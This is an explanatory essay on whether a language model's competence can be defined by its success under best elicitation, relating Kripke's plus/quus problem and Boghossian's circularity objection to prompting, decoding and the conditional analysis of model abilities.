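# Defining a language model's real competence by its behavior under best elicitation

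## Competence, favored conditions and the problem of circularity

Language models often do well on a task when it is phrased one way and badly when it is phrased another. People who evaluate them therefore separate competence, meaning what a system knows or is able to do, from performance, meaning what it actually outputs under given conditions, scored against a standard. Evaluators commonly infer competence from performance under good conditions. If a careful prompt, some written reasoning or a little further training brings out the right answer, they conclude that the model "really" had the competence all along. Philosophers of language considered a similar idea in the 1980s, in theories that said a speaker means by a word whatever he or she would apply it to under ideal conditions. The main objection was that nobody can pick out the ideal conditions without already knowing which applications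 are correct.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an evaluator asks a small language model "What is 37 times 48?" and tells it to reply with only a number. It outputs 1,766, which is wrong. The evaluator then asks the same question but tells the model to write out its steps. The model outputs that 37 times 50 is 1,850, that 37 times 2 is 74, and that the difference is 1,776, which is right. The query, meaning the question posed, is the same both times. The background conditions, meaning everything else about how the evaluator puts the query to the model and reads the output, have changed.

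Suppose a language model multiplies two-digit numbers correctly when it can write out the steps and fails when it can't. One interpretation is that the model knows how to multiply, and the ban on written steps was an auxiliary demand, meaning something a test requires that is not part of the competence being tested. Another is that the model cannot multiply two-digit numbers, and the written steps replaced that problem with easier ones. Both interpretations fit the two outputs. To choose between them, the evaluator needs a reason to treat one set of background conditions as the one that reveals competence, and the most readily available reason is that the model got the answer right under those conditions.

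### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks drawn from a fixed list. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes for every token on the list a probability that this token comes next. The text that a user or evaluator supplies is the prompt. A program picks a next token on the basis of the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, which is now the model's context. The probability of a whole answer y₁ … yₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product of the probabilities at each step:

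P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Decoding is the procedure for picking tokens. The program can take the most probable token every time, or it can draw at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the program draws them in those proportions at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the proportions shift to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they flatten to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most probable token approaches one. "The model's answer" therefore depends on the choice of decoding rule, because the same probabilities can yield a single fixed answer under one rule and a spread of answers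 under another.

Chain-of-thought is text in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the steps change the probabilities of the final answer. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. Unlike prompting, it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Usually, a program or a person scores the outputs against an answer key, which stores the correct answers.

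Elicitation is any choice of prompt, decoding, reasoning budget, tools or fine-tuning made to bring out what a model can do. "Best elicitation" is whichever of these choices does this best, and the first difficulty is defining "best".

### Plus, quus and the possibility of error

The philosophical debate goes back to an example in Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. Imagine a woman who has done many sums but never one with a number as large as 57. The assumption costs nothing, since, as Jackman, in *Answering Kripke’s Skeptic*, observes, there must be some number for which it holds. She now meets 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic tells her that this is a mistake by her own standards, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus. Jones (2011), in *Semantic Scepticism*, writes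 the function out:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5

Every sum she has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. Both functions give 57 for 23 and 34, for instance. The skeptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but he asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that he even lets her consult a perfect record of everything she has done and thought, so if she still cannot produce such a fact, it is because none exists.

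Most people first answer that her dispositions make her an adder, because she would have said 125 if someone had asked her. Of Kripke's several objections to this, the one most relevant to language models concerns error. The Stanford entry illustrates it with Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith's dispositions determine what she means, then she means a function whose value for 19 and 19 is 28, and she has made no mistake. Yet we want to say that she means addition and gets it wrong.

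Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, gives an example with the same structure. A man calls horses "horse", but on a sufficiently dark night he will also call a sufficiently horsey-looking cow "horse". If the word means whatever he is disposed to apply it to, then it means *horse or cow*. This theory gets the meaning wrong, and it makes misapplying a word impossible, because every application he is inclined to make is correct by definition. Letting the majority of speakers decide does not help. Boghossian remarks that if the cow can fool one man, it can fool 17,000 others just like him, since many mistakes come from features such as bad light that mislead everyone in the same way.

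The crude theory gives an absurd result for the small model above. The model output 1,766, so the theory implies that under the numbers-only instruction it was faultlessly computing some function that maps 37 and 48 to 1,766. No evaluator describes an error this way; an evaluator with an answer key just marks the output wrong. But the key contains only facts about multiplication, so it doesn't identify which function the model was computing when it went wrong, or whether it was computing any function worth naming.

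### The repair by optimal conditions

The obvious repair is to stop counting all dispositions equally. The man's response to a horse in a paddock at noon should count toward what he means, but not his response to the cow on a dark night. Theorists who take this route appeal to optimal conditions, in which a speaker supposedly cannot err, so that the speaker's answers there fix what the word means. According to Boghossian, Fred Dretske took these to be the conditions under which the speaker first acquired the word. Others chose the conditions under which the speaker's cognitive mechanisms work as they evolved to.

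Boghossian sets two requirements for any such proposal. The conditions must really exclude error, since otherwise the speaker might still call a cow a horse under them. And the theorist must specify them without using semantic or intentional terms, that is, without mentioning what anything means or what anybody believes or intends, since otherwise the theory assumes what it set out to explain. In symbols, with O for the conditions, S for the speaker and R for any concept, the theorist needs a non-semantic O for which the following holds and can be known to hold without checking cases:

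O → (S judges that x is R → x is R)

Either requirement is easy to meet alone. "Conditions under which the speaker is infallible about color" excludes error about color, but only trivially, and Boghossian, following Crispin Wright, rules out such whatever-it-takes formulas. "Noon, clear sky, ten meters away" uses no semantic terms, but people still make mistakes under those conditions. The requirement about error is also stronger than it looks. Boghossian points out that we do not expect any state of the observer to guarantee a true judgment about an objective property such as shape, because a thing's shape does not depend on what anyone judges it to be.

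Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, takes up a simpler form of the challenge, which he credits to Andrea Guardo. A person gives one set of answers when sober and rested and another when drunk and tired. Why should the sober answers determine what the person means? One reply is that the person gets things right when sober and rested, which Berg finds plainly circular. Another is to call these conditions ideal, but then the person will give the sum under ideal conditions only if they already meant addition. A third is to call the conditions standard and explain why in biological terms, which Berg thinks is more promising but believes also fails.

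The best-developed account of the standard kind is Jared Warren's, from 2020. Warren counts a situation as normal when nothing inside or outside the person is interfering with general cognitive functioning. On this view, a person means addition if they give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations and the share of other answers shrinks toward zero as attempts increase. Berg asks what counts as interference. Oxygen affects the answers people give, but nobody wants to call it interference; Warren's defense is that human cognition evolved in its presence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more basic objection. Suppose Jones, clear-headed and sober, reliably gives the sum. We would see this if Jones meant addition and was answering correctly, but also if Jones meant some function like quus and was reliably making mistakes. To exclude the second possibility for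 all of the infinitely many rival functions, the definition of "normal" would apparently have to specify that Jones means addition.

Evaluators reason the same way when they say that a model's answers under best elicitation show what it knows. They use a description of background conditions to decide which of the model's outputs count toward its competence.

### The magpie and the currawong

Boghossian gave a general argument that no set of conditions could meet both requirements. The argument relies on holism, the fact that people form beliefs in light of their other beliefs. In his example, Neil sees a currawong and mistakes it for a magpie.

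Neil could mistake another bird for a magpie because of many different background beliefs. He might believe that magpies look just like the bird in front of him, that magpies are the only birds in the area, or that whatever the Pope says is true and the Pope has declared this bird a magpie. Given suitable background beliefs, almost any stimulus can produce almost any belief. A theorist who wants conditions under which Neil thinks "magpie" only in front of magpies must therefore exclude every background that could lead him to think it in front of something else. The theorist cannot list these backgrounds, because there is no end to them. A general description would have to refer to their content, because all they share is that they would lead someone to take a non-magpie for a magpie. Excluding them in non-semantic terms would require a non-semantic account of what makes a state a belief with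 a given content, but the theory was meant to supply that account, and a theorist who already had it would not need optimal conditions.

Earlier text in a language model's context can play the same role as Neil's background beliefs. Before the query "What is the capital of Australia?", the context might contain a news story the evaluator made up about the government moving to Sydney, ten quiz questions each followed by a wrong answer, an instruction to write the homework of a child who confuses capitals with largest cities, or the key to a code in which "Sydney" stands for Canberra. Any of these makes "Sydney" a likely output, and an ingenious enough evaluator could get almost any other output to follow the same query. The output isn't a mistake in every case, since "Sydney" is the right answer in the code. An evaluator who wants to rule out all misleading contexts has to use the word "misleading"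 or some equivalent, and that word already depends on what the query means and what the correct answer is.

Nobody can remove all of Neil's beliefs or list them exactly, but an evaluator can record a model's context token by token, along with the temperature and the version of the weights, and reproduce it at will. The description "this string of tokens, at temperature zero" contains no semantic or intentional terms. An evaluator can therefore meet Boghossian's second requirement with a few lines of code, although no theory of human meaning has met it to general satisfaction.

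The difficulty then is to specify conditions that exclude error. Specifying a particular prompt does not guarantee a true answer, because training can leave a model with widespread misconceptions that persist even when the context contains only the query. An evaluator may respond by trying two hundred prompts, scoring each against the answer key and keeping the best one. That prompt contains no semantic terms, but the evaluator used the correct answers to find it. The circularity objection is that one can specify optimal conditions only by using the facts about meaning or correctness that those conditions were meant to explain. For language models, it therefore applies mainly to how the conditions are selected and much less to how they are worded. A reader who sees only the final prompt in a published evaluation cannot tell whether the objection applies.

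### How much help is too much

Some idealization is legitimate, and Boghossian defends it against Kripke. Kripke asked how anyone could know what a person with extra brain matter would say about enormous numbers. Boghossian borrows Jerry Fodor's answer that physicists know the volume of an ideal gas would vary inversely with its pressure, even though nobody knows everything that would be true if gases consisted of ideal molecules in ideal containers.

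Boghossian warns, however, that only certain idealizations are permissible, and he concedes that we have no systematic account of which. A tortoise would overtake a hare if conditions were ideal for the tortoise, for instance if it were much bigger and faster, but nobody concludes that tortoises have the ability to overtake hares. In 1989 he thought Kripke had to show that the idealizations behind our talk of meaning are impermissible in the same way. By 2015, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was arguing that they are. A person might need a brain the size of the universe to answer questions about numbers too large for any human brain, and what such a being would say reveals as little about the person's dispositions as its chess victories would reveal about the person's chances of becoming world champion.

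The extreme cases of elicitation are easy to judge. A prompt that contains the answer will get the answer out of nearly any model. Enough fine-tuning on a test's items will raise the score on that test, but the system that then passes is partly a new one, just as a tortoise made bigger and faster would be a new animal. Correcting a typo in the question, by contrast, gives the model no improper help. Worked examples, room for written steps and light fine-tuning lie between these extremes, and each could plausibly be removing an obstacle or adding an ability. People usually say that successful elicitation "unlocks" an ability, which assumes that the ability was already there.

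### Replies to the objection

Several philosophers think that Boghossian's general argument fails. In the two-part paper by Weir and Miller, Alexander Miller separates three objections within it. The circularity objection is the one set out above. The open-endedness objection is that the list of beliefs to exclude never ends. The certification objection concerns whether anyone could confirm that a proposed set of conditions works. Miller argues that all three fail and concludes that, for all Boghossian has shown, theories that rely on optimal conditions need to be assessed case by case. If Miller is right, that still does not vindicate any of these theories. Case-by-case assessment also suits claims about language models, where "good conditions" means something different in almost every experiment.

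Podlaskowski (2010), in *Reconciling semantic dispositionalism with semantic holism*, offers a more constructive defense. He thinks the holism argument works against theories that tie a concept to a single disposition, such as applying "magpie" to all and only magpies. He proposes tying it instead to a complex of dispositions to use the expression, including the inferences the thinker draws with it. This is a version of conceptual-role semantics, the view that the content of a thought depends on the part it plays in a person's thinking. Someone might think "magpie" because she has found magpie droppings and accepts that where there are droppings there are birds. Single-disposition theorists have to treat this route as interference that the optimal conditions exclude, whereas Podlaskowski counts it as one more disposition in the network. It is related to the others because it involves the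 same symbol, and a theorist can describe that relation without mentioning content.

This weakens the holism argument. It also suggests that a model that gives correct sums, gives the same result when the order of the numbers changes, checks additions by subtraction and sets up word problems properly has shown far more competence than one that gives correct sums under a single prompt. But Podlaskowski's definition still includes a clause about appropriate conditions. He considers the objection that the clause is no longer needed, but replies that without it nothing would determine which dispositions are correct. He also declines to say which theory of those conditions is best, so his defense leaves open how to choose them, and the question now applies to many dispositions instead of one.

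Båve, in *Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions*, reduces the need for special conditions by asking less of the speaker. He thinks it was a mistake to define grasp of "plus" as a disposition to give the sum of any two numbers, just as it would be to define grasp of "prime" as a disposition to say of every number whether it is prime. A better definition would use something obvious. In his example, a person grasps the concept *and* if she infers "snow is white" from "snow is white and grass is green" at once when she considers the inference and has no motivating reason against it, and likewise infers the whole from the two parts. People hardly ever fail at this, so there is little need to make exceptions for fatigue, drink or distraction, and Båve covers stray neural faults by asking only that the conditions hold often enough. His conditions use mental notions such as considering and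 having a reason, so they would not satisfy Boghossian's ban on intentional terms. They are still sound advice about testing, because an evaluator has fewer failures to explain away when a test demands less beyond the competence in question.

Boghossian draws an anti-reductionist conclusion. If every attempt to build correctness out of dispositions fails, perhaps correctness is basic, and facts about what people think need no translation into other terms. Evaluators can easily accept the first part, because the product of 37 and 48 follows from arithmetic rather than from anyone's dispositions, and Kripke's skeptic never questioned arithmetic. The second part is harder to apply to language models. We take for granted that a human speaker means something by "plus" and ask only what she means. Whether a language model means anything by it is disputed, so an evaluator who treats the model's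 meaning as a basic fact has assumed one side of the dispute.

Interpretivists do not consider the circularity a fault. On their account, associated with Donald Davidson and David Lewis, people believe and mean whatever the best overall interpretation attributes to them, and an interpreter has to start by assuming that the other person is mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. Kripke's description of ordinary practice is similar: Smith judges that Jones means addition only if Jones's answers agree with those Smith is inclined to give. Using an answer key would then be part of attributing knowledge to a model or a person.

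Boghossian has a good objection to the Smith and Jones story. If Smith knows that he is drunk and bad at sums that evening, it would be absurd for him to demand that Jones agree with him. He should demand agreement only with answers he gives when he is a reliable calculator, but then the test is whether Jones gives the sum, and Smith's own answers no longer matter. The interpreter's standards matter because the interpreter takes them to be correct. A mistake in the answer key is a mistake in the evaluation, however many evaluators share it. Lewis adds that among interpretations that fit the evidence, we should prefer those that assign more natural meanings, and he says quus is "worse by a disjunction" than plus. This seems right for people, but if a system came to its arithmetic by an unfamiliar route, it is less obvious that the functions humans find natural are the likely ones.

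### Two kinds of claim, and two uses of success

The force of the circularity objection depends on what the evaluator is claiming. A task-success claim is a claim that a model meets a standard the evaluator has already fixed, for example that it can add. The evaluator can legitimately use an answer key to test this. The evaluator is not trying to explain what makes 125 the correct answer to 68 + 57, so counting how often the model outputs 125 is not circular. The claim can still be wrong if the conditions give the model the answer, or if the evaluator picks the prompt that scored highest on a set of questions and then reports that same score. That score will be too high, because the best of two hundred prompts did well partly by luck. Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another removes most of this error.

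A rule-attribution claim says which rule the model itself follows, such as addition rather than some function that agrees with addition on the tested cases. The skeptic's problem applies in full to such claims. A model that has output the correct sum for every pair of numbers below 57 has behaved as both an adder and a quadder would. Testing it on 68 + 57 will expose a quadder whose threshold is 57, and experiments work in much the same way when they give models longer additions than they are used to. Each test rules out particular rival rules but not others. Quus itself is not a practical concern, but some similar alternatives are realistic, such as a procedure that carries correctly only up to a certain number of digits, or one that memorizes some sums and guesses the rest.

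Inspecting a model's internal mechanism can distinguish a lookup table from a carrying procedure even where their outputs match, but it doesn't determine which outputs are errors. Kripke, answering a similar suggestion about machines, argued that real machines break down, and that an output can be called a breakdown only by reference to what the machine was meant to compute. A calculator's designer intended it to add, but a language model's developers trained it to predict text and, later, to give responses that score well, and in most cases nobody designed its procedure for arithmetic. If that procedure fails on thirty-digit numbers, it can be described either as a defective way of adding or as a correct way of computing something narrower. One description may be more convenient for explanation. The conditions under which the model does best cannot show which description is right, because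 the evaluator called them best on the assumption that addition was the target.

An evaluator can also treat success under good conditions either as evidence of competence or as its definition. Wright drew a similar distinction, which Boghossian discusses, between subjects where our best judgments track independent facts and subjects where they determine the facts. What is fashionable belongs to the second group, since nothing is fashionable apart from what people judge to be so. If elicited success is only evidence, it can mislead, and further tests can overturn the conclusion. The model may have been lucky or may have seen the test questions in training, and its failure under another prompt may also be informative. But some people define a capability as success when the model tries. On that definition, an evaluator can't call a success under the favored conditions spurious, unless the definition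 already excludes the ways it could be. The crude theory of "horse" has the same problem, because it makes every application of the term correct.

Anyone who claims that a model has a competence because it succeeds under favorable conditions can therefore expect three questions. Did the evaluator choose the conditions by a rule set in advance, by analogy with what helps people, or by trying many and keeping the best? Were correct answers used to describe the conditions or to search for them? Could the model meet every condition and still be wrong?

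## Defining a capability as success when the model tries

An evaluator who defines competence as success under good conditions needs some way to set aside success of the wrong kind. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) try to build one into the definition itself. They start from what they take to be the working definition among people who build and test models:

A model can do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which it reliably does X across queries.

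The phrase "some background conditions" separates competence from performance, because a model that fails with a terse prompt still has the capability if it succeeds with a better one. Harding and Sharadin interpret background conditions broadly. They treat the model as only the function that turns a list of tokens into a score for every possible next token, so the conditions include the prompt, the temperature, the decoding procedure and the program that splits text into tokens. The word "reliably" excludes a single lucky answer, which a program drawing tokens at random would also eventually produce.

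*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) instead defines capability as a model's stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items and conditions. Under this definition, nobody has to decide which conditions are best. But if a model multiplies correctly only when it can write out the steps, it has one pattern with written steps and another without, and the definition doesn't settle whether it can multiply.

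### Right answers by coincidence

Harding and Sharadin think the usual definition credits models with too many capabilities. Suppose a user types "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model outputs 57. The answer is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add. The same is true if the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60 and the model outputs 57. In both cases the model is doing something other than adding, and its output happens to equal the sum.

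The example does not yet refute the definition, because the same instruction also produces 57 for 40 + 41, so it doesn't make the model reliable. But Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function from queries to inputs. An evaluator could therefore write a program that works out each sum and puts it in the instruction, so that the model receives "Whatever I ask, output 81" before the question about 40 + 41. The model would then answer every query correctly, and the usual definition would count it as able to add, even though the evaluator's program did the adding.

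The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a similar case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s, answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. Three years later the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that the horse failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been using small changes in the questioner's expression to tell when to stop tapping. Anyone looking for the conditions under which Hans did best would have chosen a visible questioner who knew the answer, and so would have kept the cues he relied on.

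Coincidental success can also be reliable without any hint from the questioner. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries and is nearly always right. He may have seen all these vases before, with their labels, or he may sort them by wear, and in this collection the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Both happen with language models. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another largely by using shortcuts, such as checking how many words the sentences shared. Its scores fell on items where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023, while testing GPT-4's causal reasoning, that the model had memorized much of a well-known set of cause-and-effect pairs.

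Memorized test data is a general problem because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which often includes the questions and answers of published benchmarks. Few developers of commercial models release their training data, so outsiders must look for indirect signs of memorization. For instance, they can give the model part of a test item and see whether it completes the rest word for word. Even if it doesn't, the model may still be doing what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, which is piecing together an answer from similar questions in its training data.

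Mitchell also describes an experiment on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out how one colored grid turns into another. Her group asked three reasoning models for both the finished grid and the rule. In about 70% of the cases where the models got the grid right, they also stated the rule the puzzle's designer had intended, compared with about 90% for people. The other rules either did not fit the examples or fit them using a feature the designer had not meant to test. A model may not state the rule it actually used, so the remaining 30% only roughly measures coincidental success, but it is large enough to matter for a benchmark that scores only the grid.

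Memorization can still be all a job requires. Kevin would do well at an auction house that only handled vases he had seen. Harding and Sharadin would say that he has an ability specific to that workplace but lacks the general one. Evaluators usually want to claim that a model has the general ability.

### The conditional analysis and its test

Harding and Sharadin's remedy is to add a condition. According to their conditional analysis of model abilities:

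A model can do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which, reliably across queries, it succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X.

The conditional analysis adapts an old proposal about people, that they can do whatever they would do if they tried. Harding and Sharadin use "trying" as shorthand for the clause about explanation, and they add that their analysis doesn't depend on whether this is really trying. The clause helps with interpreting refusals. Developers train many models to turn down harmful requests, so a model's refusal to write a phishing email is poor evidence that it can't write one. On the conditional analysis, a refusal isn't an attempt, so it doesn't count as a failure.

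Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioral test for what a model is trying to do, based on the idea that a good explanation lets us predict what would happen if circumstances were different. An output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when the evaluator changes the input in ways relevant to X, and stays the same when the changes are irrelevant. For 23 + 34, replacing 23 with 24 is a relevant change, and rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" is an irrelevant one. If the model has been instructed to output 57, replacing 23 with 24 does not change the output, so the model was not trying to add.

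In the extended version, every instruction contains the right sum. If the evaluator changes the query and lets the program write a new instruction to match, the output changes just as it would if the model were adding. The evaluator therefore has to change only the instruction, say from "output 81" to "output 82". The output then changes even though the question about 40 + 41 has not, which shows that the model is following the instruction rather than adding.

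The full protocol has five steps:

1. The evaluator fixes what will count as doing X and generates many queries.
2. The evaluator chooses several sets of background conditions and carries out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. The model produces an output for every query.
4. Using a test registered in advance, the evaluator checks whether each output was an attempt at X and discards those that were not.
5. If there is a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries, it can do X. If there is none, it can't.

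A definition of this form can give the wrong answer when the model never tries. Harding and Sharadin consider a model trained so well that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. The model might still produce hate speech if it tried, yet we would want to say that training had removed the ability. They suggest adopting an amendment from Mandelkern and colleagues' work on human abilities. To be able to do X, the model must have some action practically available to it that would lead to its doing X if it tried that action. An action's availability depends on how probable the model makes the texts that would count as performing it. The amendment gives the right result here, but it makes ability a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how improbable an action can be and still count as available.

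### Where the correct answers come in

The evaluator needs correct answers at two steps of this protocol. In step 5, the evaluator uses them to score the attempts, which is unobjectionable for a claim about task success. Less obviously, the evaluator also needs them in step 4 to separate attempts from non-attempts. Replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 34 should change the output, but replacing it with 24 + 33 should not, because the sum is still 57. If f is the function the model is supposed to compute, the output should change between queries q and q′ only when f(q) ≠ f(q′). The evaluator must therefore know f to tell which changes are relevant, and a different choice of f makes different changes relevant.

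Harding and Sharadin do not discuss the following case, which is this reference's own. Suppose a model computes quus, so that it outputs the sum when both numbers are below 57 and outputs 5 otherwise. An evaluator who wants to know whether it can add registers a simple test in advance: raise the first number by one and see whether the output changes, then reword the question and see whether the output stays the same. Rewording makes no difference to this model. Raising the first number has these results:

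| Query | Output | Output with the first number raised by one | Attempt at addition? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 + 34 | 57 | 58 | Yes | Correct |
| 56 + 20 | 76 | 5 | Yes | Correct |
| 68 + 57 | 5 | 5 | No | Discarded |
| 20 + 90 | 5 | 5 | No | Discarded |

The model answers 5 to both 68 + 57 and 69 + 57. A model trying to add would give different answers, so the evaluator concludes that this one was not trying and discards the output. This removes the answer to 68 + 57, on which Kripke's skeptic built his case, before anything is scored. The same thing happens whenever either number is 57 or more. Only the small sums remain, and the model gets all of them right. Since it succeeds every time it is judged to be trying, the evaluator concludes that it can add.

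As a safeguard against this kind of result, Harding and Sharadin advise trusting a verdict less the more outputs the evaluator has discarded, and being particularly cautious when the model tries only on a narrow range of queries. How much this helps depends on the range of queries tested. If both numbers run from 0 to 99, the evaluator keeps the outputs for only 3,249 of the 10,000 possible queries and would notice discarding about two-thirds of them. If both run from 0 to 59, the evaluator keeps 3,249 of 3,600, and the loss of fewer than one in ten could be mistaken for ordinary noise. The safeguard works best when the evaluator has tested far beyond the threshold, as in the first case, but there the model's plain score of 32% would have revealed the problem anyway.

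Registering the test in advance stops the evaluator from adjusting it to suit the results, but it doesn't guarantee that the test is good. An evaluator who had registered a bigger change, such as replacing 68 + 57 with 40 + 30, would have seen the output go from 5 to 70. That evaluator would have counted the 5 as an attempt, marked it wrong, and reached the opposite conclusion about the same model.

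Harding and Sharadin also admit that behavior doesn't always settle which capability a model has. Their test cannot separate two capabilities that produce the same behavior under all conditions. For a capability such as translation, where every detail of the input may matter, there may also be no irrelevant changes to try. In such cases they recommend looking inside the model. These limits are real, but they don't apply to the quus case. Quus and addition give different answers to 68 + 57, so one answer is enough to tell them apart, and the evaluator discarded it.

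The definition also has trouble with systematic mistakes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Smith forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. A model that did the same would pass the test for trying to add, since it would answer 27 to 18 + 19 and stick to 28 when the evaluator reworded the original question. The evaluator would score the 28 as a failed attempt, which seems right. But the definition refers to the *best* explanation, and Harding and Sharadin hold that one explanation is better than another if it predicts the outputs better across a range of altered circumstances. "It adds each column and drops the carry" predicts this model's outputs better than "it adds" does. Read literally, then, the definition implies that the model never tried to add and succeeded perfectly at something else. Any sufficiently regular error would stop counting as an error in the same way, just as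 mistaking a cow for a horse on a dark night stopped being a mistake once "horse" meant *horse or cow*. To count the 28 as an error, the evaluator needs a reason other than predictive accuracy for taking addition to be the target.

The conditional analysis is therefore much better for identifying false successes than for deciding which failures to excuse. An evaluator can reduce the risk of excusing the wrong failures by fixing the range of queries first and reporting the score on all of them alongside the score on attempts. It would also help to discard an output only when there is evidence other than a mismatch with the target function that the model didn't try, such as an explicit refusal. With those precautions, the evidence still supports the claim that the quus model can add numbers below 57, but not the broader claim that it can add. Even without them, the evidence didn't support the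 rule-attribution claim that the model follows the rule for addition.

### Competence under ideal conditions

Whereas Harding and Sharadin worried mainly about successes that are weak evidence of a capability, Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, worry about failures. They argue that researchers readily accept that a model can pass a test without having the competence being tested, but rarely consider that it can fail despite having it. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a normative standard of success "under ideal conditions".

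In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) state the underlying principle that a failure shows a capacity is missing only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having that capacity. Their example is counting the letter *r* in "strawberry", which language models have often got wrong. A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and so have no direct access to its letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit of perception and think it reveals little about the model's cognitive abilities.

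Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor that can hide a competence. The most familiar is the auxiliary task demand. For example, Hu and Frank found that models can seem to know less about grammar when asked for explicit judgments than when assessed by the probabilities they assign.

Test-time computational bottlenecks are limits on how much computation a model performs before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate them with an experimental model that can repeat an internal processing step as often as the experimenter chooses, without generating intermediate text. Its task was to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions, the model gave a higher probability to "jars", which is wrong. With the same question and weights but more repetitions,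 it favored "glow sticks".

In mechanistic interference, a model has learned a good procedure, but another process interferes with it. Nanda and colleagues observed this in small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The networks had already learned a general procedure while memorized answers were still causing errors on new sums. Their scores rose once further training had removed the memorized answers.

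The definition is circular if ideal conditions are simply conditions free of auxiliary factors, because a factor is auxiliary if it is not part of the competence, and the competence is what the system can do under ideal conditions. Millière and Rathkopf offer a criterion that might avoid this circularity. Discussing the grammar experiments, they say that a demand is genuine if it degrades performance, and auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the competence in question.

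An evaluator with an answer key can easily check whether a demand degrades performance, but this test rules out very few demands. Longer numbers degrade performance at addition, and nobody considers them an extraneous demand for that reason. Whether a demand is extraneous depends mostly on whether it is conceptually independent of the competence being measured. The demand in the grammar experiments seems to be independent, since people can speak grammatically without being able to judge sentences on request. Counting the letters in "strawberry" is a harder case. Access to letters is independent of the ability to count, so an evaluator measuring counting would attribute a failure to tokenization. But access to letters is a large part of knowing how words are spelled, so an evaluator measuring spelling could not set it aside as extraneous. No experiment can settle which evaluator is right,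 because they differ only in what they set out to measure.

Millière and Rathkopf add that it matters whether a failure is caused by the parts and operations that explain the system's success when things go well, or by some other part. This is an improvement because it gives researchers something to look for inside the model. But researchers still need an answer key to decide which runs went well. That is a problem when they are testing a rule-attribution claim rather than a task-success claim, because they would be using the disputed rule to select those runs.

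Millière and Rathkopf also expect researchers to revise their descriptions of a competence and their accounts of its mechanism together as evidence comes in, rather than apply the criterion mechanically. They treat both success and failure as evidence that later findings can overturn. They also require a competence to be general. A model that relied on a giant table of memorized sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not do new ones, but a model with a general method would be, even if that method were very different from the human one. They call the refusal to accept such a method "mechanistic chauvinism". The requirement of generality excludes memorization but does not specify how general a method must be, and the quus model has a method that works for thousands of sums it has never seen.

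### The alphabet dispute

Millière and Rathkopf apply their criterion to a dispute about analogies. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people say i j k m. Douglas Hofstadter devised these letter-string puzzles to study how people see one situation as like another. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 scored higher than the average for a group of undergraduates on most types of letter-string puzzle, and concluded that a capacity for analogical reasoning had emerged in the model. Other researchers suspected that the model was drawing on similar puzzles in its training data.

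To find out, Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, put the alphabet in a new order and included that order in the prompt. In it, the letters b f z t n follow one another, and so do p d i c s. If b f z t changes to b f z n, then p d i c should change to p d i s. The rule is the same as before, but a model can no longer rely on its familiarity with the usual alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version. They made 28 alphabets by reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and made others from symbols. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people were right 75% of the time, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well on every alphabet, while the models' scores fell as the alphabets became less familiar. Lewis and Mitchell tried three prompts and used the one that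 gave the best performance, so they didn't choose a prompt that made the models look bad.

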